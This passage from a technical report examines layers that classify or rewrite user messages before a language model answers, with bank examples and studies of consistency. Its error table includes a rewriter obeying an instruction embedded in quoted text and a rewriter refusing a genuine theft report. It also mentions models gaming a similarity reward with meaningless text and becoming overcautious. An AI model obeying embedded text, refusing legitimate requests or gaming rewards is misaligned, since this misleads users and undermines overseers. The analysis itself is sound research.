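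Open-ended forms offer another way to detect out-of-scope messages. If a bank customer asks for a birthday card and the model writes "ask about greeting cards", the lack of an exact match on the list suggests that the message is out of scope. Similarity matching makes this signal less reliable, because a threshold low enough to match "report card theft" to "report stolen card" may also match "ask about greeting cards" to "ask about bank cards". A developer who tunes the threshold only on messages with a listed intent will see the benefit of lowering it but not these false matches, so the tuning data should also include messages that fit nothing on the list.

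### From labels to commands

A single label is a poor fit for a message such as "send Ana £50, no, make it £60, and what's my balance?" It contains two requests and a correction. Rasa's newer design, called CALM (Conversational AI with Language Models), has a language model translate each message into commands instead of choosing one intent. For this message, the commands might be:

```
start flow: transfer money
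set recipient: Ana
set amount: 60
start flow: check balance
```

The developer writes the flows, and ordinary code executes them. The transfer flow might check that Ana is a saved recipient, ask which account to use and request confirmation before transferring any money. The language model interprets the customer's messages but does not control whether the confirmation step applies.

The model also receives the conversation as input when it writes the commands. If the assistant has just asked for an amount, the model turns "sixty" into a command to set the amount. If the customer asks a question instead, the model can start another flow, and the assistant can return to the transfer afterwards. With an older assistant, the designer would have had to plan for many such detours.

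The types of command and the names of the flows form a closed list, while values such as "Ana" and "60" come from the message. Code can reject a flow that doesn't exist or an amount above the customer's balance, but if the model writes 50 when the customer meant £60, code can't detect the error because both are valid amounts. Once the commands are correct, the wording of the message no longer affects how the flow runs. In that respect, CALM is closer to the ideal layer than an assistant whose main model rereads the raw input.

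Prabhu (2026), in *Framework for Normalizing Multi-Vendor Network Inputs for LLM-Assisted Network Management*, proposes a related design for text from network equipment instead of customers. The document, dated October 2026, is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and is not itself a standard.

The system proposed in the draft first classifies each input as a performance reading, a configuration change or a response to an earlier operation. It applies fixed rules, such as keyword lists, and uses a small language model if no rule matches or the rules conflict. A line reading "Error rate: 2%" would probably need the model, because "error rate" is on the list of performance terms and "error" is on the list for responses.

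A second component then extracts and standardizes the values. Different manufacturers call the same measurement "rx_errors", "input errors" or "receive_errors", and the component gives it one name. It can also convert a ratio such as 8/10 to 80%. Another component turns the resulting record into a prompt for the central model. When confidence is low, the system can attach the original text for a person to review.

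Trying rules first makes sense here because equipment repeats the same message formats, while customers rarely phrase a complaint the same way twice. But the draft requires the classifier to choose exactly one of three categories, so it would have to mislabel a message that fits none of them, such as a login banner. Prabhu leaves open which techniques would standardize the inputs best, so the draft is a design to test, not evidence that such a layer works.

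### Classifying a message to choose a model

Routers also classify messages, but to decide which model should answer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT's router chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned before answering. OpenAI said the choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic routing for users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan and gave them the fast model by default.

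A router of this kind passes the user's message unchanged to the chosen model, so it is not a canonicalization layer. It can even increase the effect of wording. If one bank customer asks "should I pay off my loan early?" and another asks the same thing in a long, careful paragraph, the router may send them to different models. Their answers may then differ because of the models themselves, as well as any sensitivity to wording within each model.

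The bank could avoid some of this by classifying the intent first and choosing the model based only on the label. Every message labeled "early loan repayment" would go to the reasoning model, and every message labeled "card not arrived" to the fast one. Two wordings could still reach different models if the classifier gave them different labels, but the bank could find those cases by testing the classifier, without comparing the models' answers.

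## How do products rewrite prompts with a language model?

A rewriter produces a new message, which the next component processes as if the user had written it. Unlike an intent classifier, a rewriter doesn't need a list of possible requests. Companies mostly use rewriters to add detail to image requests, improve search queries, and make follow-up messages understandable without the earlier conversation.

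### Images and video

A language model rewrote every prompt that developers sent to the image model DALL-E 3 on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, until Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 from the service on March 4, 2026. In an example from Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the developer sends six words, "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline", and the image model receives 86. The rewritten prompt adds a setting sun, the Space Needle, high-rise buildings, green parks, the blue water of Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier in the distance.

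This is enhancement, because the rewriter adds details the user didn't ask for. Someone who had pictured Seattle in the rain would get a sunset. Microsoft also describes the rewriting as non-deterministic, so the same six words can lead to a different rewrite the next time. A canonicalization layer should do the opposite and turn many inputs into one output.

The rewriter's instructions also steered prompts away from copyrighted characters, public figures and other content that Microsoft restricts. A content filter then checked the rewritten prompt.

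OpenAI's current service for developers works in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a language model such as GPT-5.5 revises the prompt before the main model, a separate image model, draws the picture. In OpenAI's example, the developer asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, makes both animals cute and friendly, and asks for a heartwarming style.

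The prompt could have meant that the scarf belonged to the cat, so the rewriter resolved an ambiguity and also added a style that nobody had requested. A canonicalization layer would have to assign the scarf to the same animal every time.

Google lets users turn off its prompt rewriters. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* covers the rewriter for the image model Imagen, and its *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* covers the one for the video model Veo. The Veo rewriter can add camera movements and sound effects to the prompt. Google warns that turning off either rewriter may affect the quality of the result and how closely it matches the prompt. One plausible reason is that these models learn from detailed descriptions, so a very short prompt is unlike most of their training data.

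In Google Cloud's example, a developer requests two pictures of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, in the style of Van Gogh. The response contains a different rewrite for each picture. The first gives the raccoon a tuxedo, and the second gives it a suit with a black jacket. This variety is useful to someone who wants several pictures to choose from, but a bank customer who asks the same question twice wants the same answer.

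The table shows what control developers have over each rewriter. OpenAI and Microsoft return the rewritten text in a field called `revised_prompt`.

| Image or video model | On by default? | Can developers turn it off? | Can developers see the rewrite? | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 on Azure | Yes | No | Yes | None since March 2026 |
| GPT Image | Yes | No off switch described | Yes | Up to gpt-image-2, with language models up to GPT-5.5 (June 2026) |
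| Imagen | Yes | Yes | Only if the original has fewer than 30 words | Three Imagen 4 models and one Imagen 3 model (March 2026) |
| Veo | Yes | Yes | Only if the original has fewer than 30 words | Veo 2 (June 2026) |

Newer models may behave differently. In June 2026, Veo 3 was already available, but Google Cloud listed only Veo 2 for the rewriter setting. Microsoft's page also applies to any other Azure image model that returns a revised prompt.

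Because of Google's 30-word limit, a developer who sends a longer prompt can't tell from the response whether the rewriter changed it or what text the main model received. People who care about exact wording probably write longer prompts, so the limit may hide the rewrite from the people most interested in seeing it.

Even when developers can see the rewrite, the person who typed the prompt sees it only if the developer's app displays it. By contrast, Google's own web console for Imagen has a "Help me write" button that shows the enhanced prompt in a box, where the user can edit it and remove unwanted details before using it.

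### Search queries

Many assistants answer questions using a company's documents. They first search for relevant passages, a step called retrieval, and then a language model writes an answer from those passages. Customers often use different words from the documents, so some products rewrite the question before searching.

Cloudflare's *System prompt*, part of the documentation for its AI Search product, shows how a question can become a string of keywords. "How to fix a bike tire that's gone flat" becomes "bicycle tire repair puncture fix patch inflate maintenance flat tire inner tube replacement". An example in Mistral AI's *Query preprocessing* goes the other way. The keywords "rag mistral" become "What is Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Mistral AI?" (Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the technical name for answering from retrieved documents.)

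The two companies rewrite queries into opposite forms because the best query depends on the documents and the search method. Mistral also offers a tool that splits a question into several. "How does RAG work?" becomes one question about what RAG is, one about its retrieval step and one about how it generates answers. The system searches for each and combines the results. Mistral estimates that an ordinary rewrite adds 100 to 500 milliseconds, and suggests skipping it when questions are already well formed. For example, a developer could rewrite only queries of one or two words.

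Extra search terms can include guesses. An earlier version of Cloudflare's *Query rewriting* gives the example of a user who asks what to do when an API call (a request from one program to another) keeps failing. The rewritten query adds authentication headers, rate limiting and timeouts, although the user named no cause. These guesses do limited harm in a search, because the model that writes the answer can disregard irrelevant passages. But if the rewrite replaced the user's question, the model might explain rate limits to someone who had mistyped an address.

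Cloudflare avoids this problem by using the rewrite only for the search. It explains that the main model receives the retrieved passages together with the user's original query. Errors in the rewrite therefore can't alter the question, but uniform treatment is no longer guaranteed, because the main model still reads the raw input.

Microsoft's *Rewrite queries with semantic ranker in Azure AI Search (Preview)* describes a feature that searches with both the user's original query and a language model's rewrites of it. For "newer hotel near the water with a great restaurant", the model writes five alternatives, including "new waterfront hotels with top-rated restaurants", and the service searches with all six versions. Every alternative changes "newer" to "new", which slightly changes the request, and Microsoft warns that rewrites may lose exact terms such as product codes. Including the original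 query limits the effect of such changes. In this example, the top hotel is the same with and without rewriting. Developers can see the alternatives only in a debugging mode that Microsoft advises against using in a live product.

Vectara's *Intelligent Query Rewriting* takes a condition such as a country out of the question and makes it a filter on the documents, which leaves a simpler query such as "What are some of the highest grossing movies?" A filter excludes every document that doesn't match, whereas an extra search term usually only changes the ranking. A wrong filter is therefore harder for the rest of the system to make up for than a wrong search term.

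### Rewrites that replace the message

Some chatbots replace the user's message with the rewrite. *Rewrite utterance task*, from the chatbot company inGenious AI, describes a rewriter that shortens long messages, corrects errors and brings the vocabulary closer to the chatbot's subject. An intent classifier then looks for an intent that matches the new text. At the bank, such a rewriter might turn "still no sign of the plastic" into "my card has not arrived", which the classifier could easily recognize.

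The developer can run the rewriter before any matching, or only when the classifier matches the original message with low confidence. NeMo Guardrails, the toolkit that Rebedea and colleagues described, also lets developers rephrase a message, or mask sensitive data in it, before further processing.

Replacing the user's message with a rewrite lets the product treat messages uniformly, but the rewrite then has to include everything that matters. If a customer writes "card still not here and I fly on Friday", the rewrite "My new card has not arrived" leaves out why the request is urgent, and no later component can recover that information.

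Users of inGenious AI's chatbots do not see the rephrased message, but developers can find it in the logs of a test tool. According to *Rewrite utterance task*, the platform does not run the rewriter during regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work. Developers can test the rewriter separately, but regression tests alone do not cover the path that rewritten messages take in the live product.

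### Filling in the conversation

If a shop's assistant asks "Would you like to see some bikes?" and the customer replies "sure", a search for "sure" would find nothing useful. A rewriter that also receives the assistant's question can turn the reply into "show me some bikes".

LivePerson's *Enhancing the user's query using conversation context* describes a customer who discusses mobile phone plans and then writes "Sign me up!" By default, the system searches with only the latest message. With the enhancement on, it sends earlier messages to a small language model, which rephrases the request to make sense on its own. In the current version of Cloudflare's *Query rewriting*, the system rewrites only follow-up messages. It searches for "What is Cloudflare Workers?" as written, then rewrites the next question, "How do I deploy one?", as "deploy Cloudflare Worker getting started".

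Google (2022) described this technique in Google Assistant and compared it with applying rules to intents and their details. Rephrasing produces ordinary text, so it works with any component that answers questions or carries out actions. If a customer asks the bank "How much did I spend in March?" and then "and April?", the rewriter could turn the follow-up into "How much did I spend in April?" The rest of the system could then handle it like the first message of a conversation. This is much closer to canonicalization than adding a sunset to a skyline, because it gives a follow-up the same wording as the equivalent complete question.

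As in NeMo Guardrails, the layer's input is the whole conversation. The layer computes c(x, h) instead of c(x), where x is the message and h is everything before it. For example, "Sure" should become a request to see bikes after an offer to show them, but a request to block a card after "Shall I block your card?" The equivalence classes therefore contain pairs of a message and a history, and there are far more pairs than messages. Testing 20 short replies after each of 50 histories takes 1,000 tests.

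The history also includes the assistant's replies, which can vary between runs, so two customers who type the same messages may give the rewriter different inputs. A developer can leave out the history, which is the default on inGenious AI's platform, but then the rewriter can't interpret a message like "sure".

A product can limit the risk by rewriting only the messages that need it. *Detecting Ambiguities to Guide Query Rewrite for Robust Conversations* (2025) describes an assistant for business software that first classifies each question as ambiguous or clear. If a user asks "What is a segment?" and then "How many do I have?", the second question is ambiguous, so the assistant rewrites it. It leaves clear questions unchanged, because rewriting them could introduce errors without any benefit.

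### A test on real chatbot prompts

*Conversational User-AI Intervention* (Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh et al., 2025), a study led by Microsoft, tested rewriting on prompts from the public. The researchers took about 4,900 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs, in which a user had expressed dissatisfaction with an answer. They gave a rewriter the prompt that had produced that answer, along with the conversation before it.

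The rewriter first decided whether a prompt needed no, some or heavy modification. It left good prompts alone and rewrote the others, listing its improvements and its assumptions about the user's goals. The first step resembles the check for ambiguity, but here the same model decides whether to rewrite and does the rewriting, so one misunderstanding can affect both steps.

A chatbot then answered the new prompt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compared the new prompt and answer with the original pair on a five-point scale, with the two pairs in random order. The table shows how often it preferred the new pair.

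| Rewriter | Model that answered | New version better | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 79.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 36.5% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Ministral 3B | Ministral 3B | 42.6% | 56.7% |
| Ministral 3B | GPT-4o | 66.8% | 31.8% |

Sarkar and colleagues conclude that even small models can write useful rewrites if a stronger model answers them. But the score also depends on the answering model, and changing only that model raised it by 22 points for Llama's rewrites. Since the original answers came from old logs, the 79.6% in the table's first row combines the effects of rewriting and of having GPT-4o answer. The researchers could have separated the two by having GPT-4o answer the original prompts as well.

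The choice of conversations also favored the rewrites. Every original answer had disappointed someone, so a second attempt at the unchanged prompt might often have won too. The judge saw each answer beside its own prompt, so an answer could also win by fitting a rewrite that had moved away from the user's request.

Rewriting worked better in longer conversations, where the rewriter had more context. For GPT-4o mini, the share of wins rose from 68% in conversations of fewer than five turns to 81% in longer ones. For GPT-4o, it rose from 78% to 83%.

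Five of the researchers checked a sample of 100 conversations by hand. They rated 23% of the pairs as equally good, which GPT-4o never did in this sample. On the remaining pairs, their verdicts agreed moderately with GPT-4o's (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

They also rated how well each rewrite kept the user's intent, knowing which prompt was the rewrite. They judged that 74% kept it strongly, 21% kept it somewhat and 5% did worse. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that helps with writing or code, but it would be worrying if a bank acted on rewritten text and one rewrite in four changed the request even a little.

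Most rewrites that kept the user's intent only improved the prompt's structure or made it more concise. In software conversations, rewrites that lost the intent tended to make the prompt more specific or spell out a goal. Restructuring or shortening a prompt was apparently less likely to lose the intent than adding to it. However, most of the low ratings came from writing requests where the rewriter had toned down explicit content.

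Sarkar and colleagues found that the rewriter made assumptions in 74 of the 100 conversations, and they considered the assumptions very plausible in 65% of those cases. Plausible assumptions did not clearly lead to better answers, and the researchers suggest that early in a conversation a model should ask the user a question instead of guessing.

### Training a rewriter with rewards

All the rewriters in that study were general-purpose models following written instructions. Developers can also train a model specifically to rewrite. *TAPR* (Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2026) did this with small open models, using reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make its high-scoring outputs more likely.

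In each round, the rewriter writes several versions of a prompt, and a larger model, which does not change during training, responds to each. The reward for a version is

R = αT + βQ

where T measures how good the larger model's response is and Q measures how good the rewritten prompt is. The weights α and β were equal. Two language models supplied the ratings for Q, which depended on whether the rewrite kept the original meaning and followed common advice on writing prompts. The training algorithm, called GRPO, then compares the rewards within the group and adjusts the rewriter toward the better versions.

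The table shows the accuracy of the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, on general-knowledge questions and school mathematics problems. It compares the original instruction with rewrites from two small models before and after training.

| Source of the instruction | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 56.3% | 82.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, untrained | 48.8% | 11.9% |
| Phi-4-mini, trained | 59.2% | 83.6% |
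| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 58.3% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 62.2% | 82.8% |

The original instruction for the mathematics problems was the single word "SOLUTION". Before training, Phi-4-mini rewrote it as a request for a Python function that adds up even numbers, which explains the 11.9%. Training fixed this, but the new rewrite scored only 1.2 points higher than the single word. On two summarization tasks, training made Llama's rewrites worse. Savolainen and colleagues trained and tested each version only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

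These experiments also provide little evidence about rewriting customers' messages. In the main tests, the rewriter changed only a general instruction, such as "Answer the question", and the new instruction applied to every question in the test. That is more like improving the bank's standing instructions to its assistant. A bad rewrite therefore affects every response. After one training run, the rewriter replaced an instruction to summarize news articles with a request for a family-friendly joke, and the larger model told jokes about all of them.

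No term in the reward favors giving two wordings of a request the same rewrite. A bank that wanted a canonicalizing rewriter could add one by giving the rewriter several paraphrases of a request and rewarding identical outputs. It would also need to penalize identical rewrites of messages that require different treatment, such as "my card never came" and "my card was taken".

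## Do these layers make a model's behavior more uniform?

Researchers can test whether a layer makes a model's behavior more uniform by sending the model several wordings of each request, with and without the layer, and counting how often the answers disagree. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) ran this test on questions about chest X-rays.

### A fixed template for X-ray questions

One benchmark contains 19,748 questions about X-rays from a hospital in Boston and another in Valencia. GPT-4 wrote three to five paraphrases of each question. A model flips on a question if its yes-or-no answer to any paraphrase differs from its answer to the original, for the same image. Six open models flipped on 8% to 58% of the questions, depending on the model and the hospital.

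Sadanandan and Behzadan then put a layer in front of one of the models, Google's MedGemma 4B. The layer uses a dictionary of synonyms to search the question for one of 14 medical findings, then puts the finding into the template "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" Both "Big heart?" and "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?" become "Is cardiomegaly present in this chest radiograph?"

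They also tested a change inside the model. One component of its internal activity was strong for formal-sounding questions and weak for casual-sounding ones, and when strong, it made the model lean toward "no". They set this component to zero for every question, with and without the template.

| Condition | Flips, Boston | Accuracy, Boston | Flips, Valencia | Accuracy, Valencia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
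| Original model | 15.6% | 78.2% | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| Template | 12.4% | 77.6% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Internal change | 10.8% | 76.9% | 33.8% | 67.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% | 30.5% | 66.8% |

The template alone produced a relative reduction in flips of 21% on the Boston X-rays and 17% on those from Valencia. The fall from 42.4% to 30.5% in Valencia also required the internal change. That change reduced flips more than the template did at both hospitals, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a bank using another company's model usually lacks.

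MedGemma ran at temperature zero, so it should nearly always give the same answer to an identical question about the same image. Most of the flips that remained under the fixed template must therefore have come from questions whose wordings still reached the model in different forms. The internal change supports this explanation. In Boston, it removed a quarter of the flips that the template had left, which would have been impossible if all the wordings had already been identical.

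One reason is that the layer passes a question through unchanged when it recognizes no finding, which happened in 12% of cases. Each question has five or six wordings, and a different answer to just one of them is enough for a flip. If the misses were independent, only about half of the questions would have all their wordings converted to the template. A miss can even create a flip. If the model would answer "yes" to two original wordings but "no" to the template, converting only one of them makes their answers disagree. The dictionary may also have matched some paraphrases to the wrong finding.

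The exact figures may be unreliable. The paper's abstract gives flip rates of 8% to 58% for six models, while its conclusion gives rates of 3% to 37% for nine, so the text apparently mixes versions of the study. Sadanandan and Behzadan also relied mainly on automatic filters to decide which paraphrases kept the original meaning.

### How accurate a layer has to be

A simple calculation shows how layer errors limit uniformity. It rests on three assumptions:

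- The layer finds the right canonical form with probability q, independently for each wording.
- The main model sees only the canonical form.
- The main model always gives the same answer to the same form.

If a layer converts each wording of a request to the right form with independent probability q, two wordings both reach that form with probability q². Only the other pairs can disagree, so the share that do is at most 1 − q². For a layer that is right 90% of the time, this limit is 19%.

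Suppose the main model, without a layer, gives different answers to 12% of pairs. The layer is sure to help only if 1 − q² is below 0.12, so q must exceed about 0.94. A layer that is right 90% of the time may therefore make behavior less uniform.

The 12% is plausible for some tasks. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, to label 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. When another model reworded the labeling instructions in three ways, 11%, 13% and 16% of the labels changed. However, these were standing instructions rather than a user's message, and the sample probably contained more borderline tasks than usual because it gave each level of exposure equal weight.

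The more consistent the main model is, the higher q must be. If the model disagrees on only 2% of pairs, q must exceed 0.99 before the layer is sure to help. Current rewriters may not reach that. In the paraphrase test by Li and colleagues, 8% of the rewrites were rejected by at least one of the two judges, although the rewriter had strict instructions to preserve every detail. Some of those may have failed only because the English was unnatural or the wording had barely changed. But canonicalizing is harder than paraphrasing, because the rewriter must preserve the meaning and also produce the same text for every wording.

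The calculation gives a worst case, and real layers can do better. If only half of the pairs outside the q² group disagree, a layer with q = 0.9 leaves 9.5% disagreement, which is below the 12%. In the X-ray study, MedGemma's answers differed on 4.8% of individual question-paraphrase pairs in Boston, so q would have needed to exceed 0.97 to guarantee an improvement. The layer recognized a finding in only 88% of cases, but flips still fell because the model often gives the same answer to two different texts.

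Errors also tend to cluster. A dictionary that lacks a rare disease will miss it in most wordings, so both wordings in a pair often fail together. In the extreme case, the layer gets either all wordings of a request right or none, and the limit for q = 0.9 falls from 19% to 10%. If the layer maps both wordings to the same wrong form, the answers will agree, but the customer may get the wrong treatment.

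### Other before-and-after tests

Evidence that rewriting helps a later component does not show that it makes behavior more uniform. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Su and colleagues, who trained a rewriter to fill in words that users had omitted or replaced with pronouns. The rewriter improved the detection of users' intentions in two live Chinese chatbots. This result measures how well the chatbots understood messages, not whether they gave the same answer to two wordings of a message.

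Li and colleagues detected no effect of rewriting on average behavior. However, they wanted rewrites that differed from the originals, so they did not test what happens when many wordings of a prompt are rewritten into the same one.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, tested assistants that search for documents before they answer, and found that paraphrases of a question often retrieved different documents. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, on average 32.5% of the documents retrieved for either of two paraphrases were retrieved for both.

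The researchers then gave the main model the same documents for every paraphrase, but left the paraphrases unchanged. A perfect layer would have this effect in a product such as Cloudflare's, which searches with the rewritten question but shows the main model the original. With Llama 3.1 8B as the main model, average agreement between answers on TriviaQA rose from 77.8% to 88.5%, as measured by a judge model. Across six sets of questions, using the same documents removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement. The tests used no random sampling, so the rest came from the main model's sensitivity to wording.

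### What a perfect layer would leave unchanged

Even if the main model receives only canonical forms, its answers can vary because of sampling, the random choice among likely next words. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a canonical form 90% of the time and "no" otherwise. Two customers whose messages share that form will get different answers in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases.

A layer may therefore remove surprisingly little disagreement. If the model says "yes" with probability p₁ to one wording and p₂ to another, the answers disagree with probability

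p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

If the canonical form gets "yes" with the average of those two probabilities, the layer reduces disagreement by only (p₁ − p₂)²/2. With probabilities of 100% and 80%, for example, disagreement falls from 20% to 18%. A canonical form that always gets the same answer would eliminate the disagreement, so the choice of form matters as well as the layer's accuracy.

Setting the temperature to zero turns off sampling, so the model always chooses the most likely next word. Many services still return different answers to identical requests, partly because computers round numbers, which means the order of additions can affect a sum. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

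A common explanation for nondeterminism in LLM inference is that graphics chips do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, argues that this is incomplete, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives exactly the same result each time.

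The same prompt can get different answers mainly because the load on the server varies, according to a passage that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. A customer's answer may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The resulting numerical differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

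Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different outputs, according to msuiche's *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. The outputs matched for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then diverged. The company released code that makes the calculations independent of batch size. A bank that runs its own model could use such code, but one that rents a model has to rely on the provider.

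### Making the main model consistent instead

Developers can also try to make the main model itself respond more consistently, which could reduce the need for a layer. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, do this by having the model compare its answers to several wordings:

1. A model writes paraphrases of the question.
2. The main model answers each wording.
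3. It shortens each answer to one or two words.
4. For each wording, it chooses the best answer from the combined list.

This procedure raised GPT-4's score for agreement between answers from 48.2 to 90.0 out of 100 on 817 questions designed to test truthfulness, each asked in five wordings. Some of the increase probably comes from the format, since short answers from a shared list have fewer ways to differ. A product would also lose some of the benefit, because each customer's message would produce its own paraphrases and list. If the product also used four paraphrases, the full procedure would take about 15 model calls per message.

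To avoid these calls, Raj and colleagues used the procedure to produce training data for smaller models. Ordinary retraining without the procedure raised Llama 3 8B's agreement score on the truthfulness questions from 21.6 to 50.1, and full retraining with the procedure's data raised it to 53.1. Retraining also reduced scores on school mathematics problems.

The Capital One and Maryland researchers used reinforcement learning instead. The main model writes g answers to each of n paraphrases, and the reward for an answer is its average similarity to the answers for the other paraphrases:

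r(i, j) = [1 / ((n − 1)g)] × Σ similarity(answer j to paraphrase i, each answer to another paraphrase)

With six paraphrases and four answers to each, the full formula compares every answer with 20 others. The researchers used a random sample of three of those 20 to save computing time. Their similarity measure counts shared words, and also shared word pairs for longer answers.

The table compares this training with standardized search, separately and together. It gives the average agreement between Llama 3.1 8B's answers to different paraphrases.

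| Question set | No training, separate searches | No training, same documents | Trained, separate searches | Trained, same documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| HotpotQA | 62.5% | 71.9% | 73.6% | 88.2% |
| 2Wiki | 65.5% | 76.4% | 77.8% | 95.5% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2% | 69.7% | 72.3% | 92.7% |
| ELI5 | 62.8% | 74.2% | 72.7% | 80.8% |
| Natural Questions | 53.2% | 68.2% | 59.3% | 75.5% |

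Training did slightly better than identical documents on the four sets with short answers and worse on the two with long answers. Combining training with identical documents did best on all six, so a bank that can train its main model might still benefit from a layer that standardizes searches.

For the short answers, the researchers also rewarded correctness, and exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 56% to 77%. For the long answers, they rewarded only similarity and penalized large departures from the original model, to keep the new one from learning to earn the reward with meaningless text. Judged accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on ELI5 and fell from 61% to 59% on Natural Questions.

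They also adapted the training method of Raj and colleagues to these long answers, but on ELI5, agreement fell from 62.8% to 45.7% and accuracy from 74% to 55.3%. Raj and colleagues designed the method for short answers and suggested removing the shortening step for longer ones, so the comparison may understate how well it works.

These methods still require someone to decide which messages should get the same answer. Pres and colleagues consider the objection that training for consistency just moves the difficulty to specifying which answers should agree. They reply that checking whether two answers agree is easier than writing consistent answers, and that language models can do much of the checking. But whether the bank trains the main model or builds a layer, it still has to decide if "my card was taken" belongs with reports of theft or with reports of cards kept by cash machines.

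Training also needs a way to keep different requests apart. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier method that brings a model's internal representations of paraphrased instructions closer together when the input and output are the same, and pushes representations apart when the instruction is the same but the input and output differ. Like the ideal layer, the method aims to treat requests in the same class alike and keep different classes separate.

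Pres and colleagues propose adding a consistency score, weighted by λ, to the usual training objective. They warn that a model could earn a good score by giving overly cautious answers that avoid contradiction, and that too much consistency could make it rigid when its answers should depend on context. They also cite an experiment by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs.

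### Uniform answers can be uniformly wrong

The X-ray study shows why a low flip rate is not enough to judge a model by. On questions about whether a finding was present in the Boston X-rays, MedGemma 27B flipped on 9.4%, compared with 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma 4B. But when Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the larger model gave the same answer as before 85% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the smaller one. The larger model may have been consistent partly because it relied on which findings are common instead of on the patient's image. It was also more accurate, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

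The template did not have this effect on MedGemma 4B, whose agreement with its blank-image answers barely changed, from 66.4% to 65.9%. Accuracy fell slightly, though, so the more uniform answers were not more often correct.

Some measures of consistency don't distinguish consistently right answers from consistently wrong ones. *RoParQ* (2025) bases its score on how much a model's accuracy varies across three wordings of a question, so a model that gets all three wrong every time shows no variation, just like one that gets all three right.

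A layer can make this problem worse for individual customers. Suppose the bank's customers ask about an overdraft fee in ten common wordings, and the main model answers seven of them correctly. If the layer converts all ten into one wording that the main model answers incorrectly, every customer is told the wrong fee, and asking again in different words no longer helps.

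## What mistakes do the layers make, and how are they measured?

In the overdraft example, the layer kept the meaning of all ten messages, but the main model got the fee wrong. A layer can also cause errors itself by changing what the customer asked. The table gives a bank example of each kind of error.

| Error | Customer's message | What the layer produces | Would the customer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
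| False merge | "A thief has my card" | "My new card has not arrived" | Yes, if the reply gives a delivery date |
| False split | "card still not here??" | "There is a problem with my card", although other wordings give "My new card has not arrived" | Rarely |
| Dropped condition | "Cancel my standing orders, but not the rent" | "Cancel my standing orders" | Perhaps only when the rent is late |
| Added content | "Can I get a loan?" | "Can I get a loan for a new car?" | Yes, if the reply mentions the car |
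| Answering instead of rewriting | "What is an overdraft?" | "An overdraft lets you spend more than you have" | Perhaps, because the main model replies to a statement |
| Obeying text it should only rewrite | "What does this letter want? 'Please reply in French.'" | The customer's question in French | Yes, if the reply is in French |
| Refusing | "A man threatened me and took my card" | "I can't help with that" | Yes, because the reply makes no sense |

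These kinds of mistakes overlap. Dropping "but not the rent" also merges two requests that need different treatment, so the same mistake may count as both a dropped condition and a false merge.

Few products show customers the rewritten input, so customers can notice an error only through its effects. Two customers would have to compare their answers to notice a false split. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of a layer's errors, because customers mostly report the ones that are easy to see.

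### Error rates of research paraphrasers

Researchers often have a language model reword test questions, and their quality checks roughly show how often such a model makes mistakes. In the paraphrase test by Li and colleagues, checks by two judge models removed 23 of the 285 rewrites by Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The researchers do not report how many of the 23 failed because of a changed meaning rather than unnatural English, too little rewording or an invalid verdict from a judge, so the 8% is not the rate at which Gemini changed the meaning. They also read 50 paraphrases and found no changed meanings. If those 50 were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, because a rewriter with that error rate would make no mistakes in 50 questions about one time in 20.

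Refusals seem to be much rarer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks. It reports that the model refused to paraphrase 31 of 53,966 questions, typically because of explicit language or other content that triggered its safety rules. But the paper's counts for the separate benchmarks add up to 52,966 questions and only 13 exclusions, 11 of them from a collection of school English exams. The refusal rate is about 0.06% using the first set of counts and 0.02% using the second. Bank customers probably describe threats and fraud more often than exam questions do, so a bank's rewriter might refuse more often.

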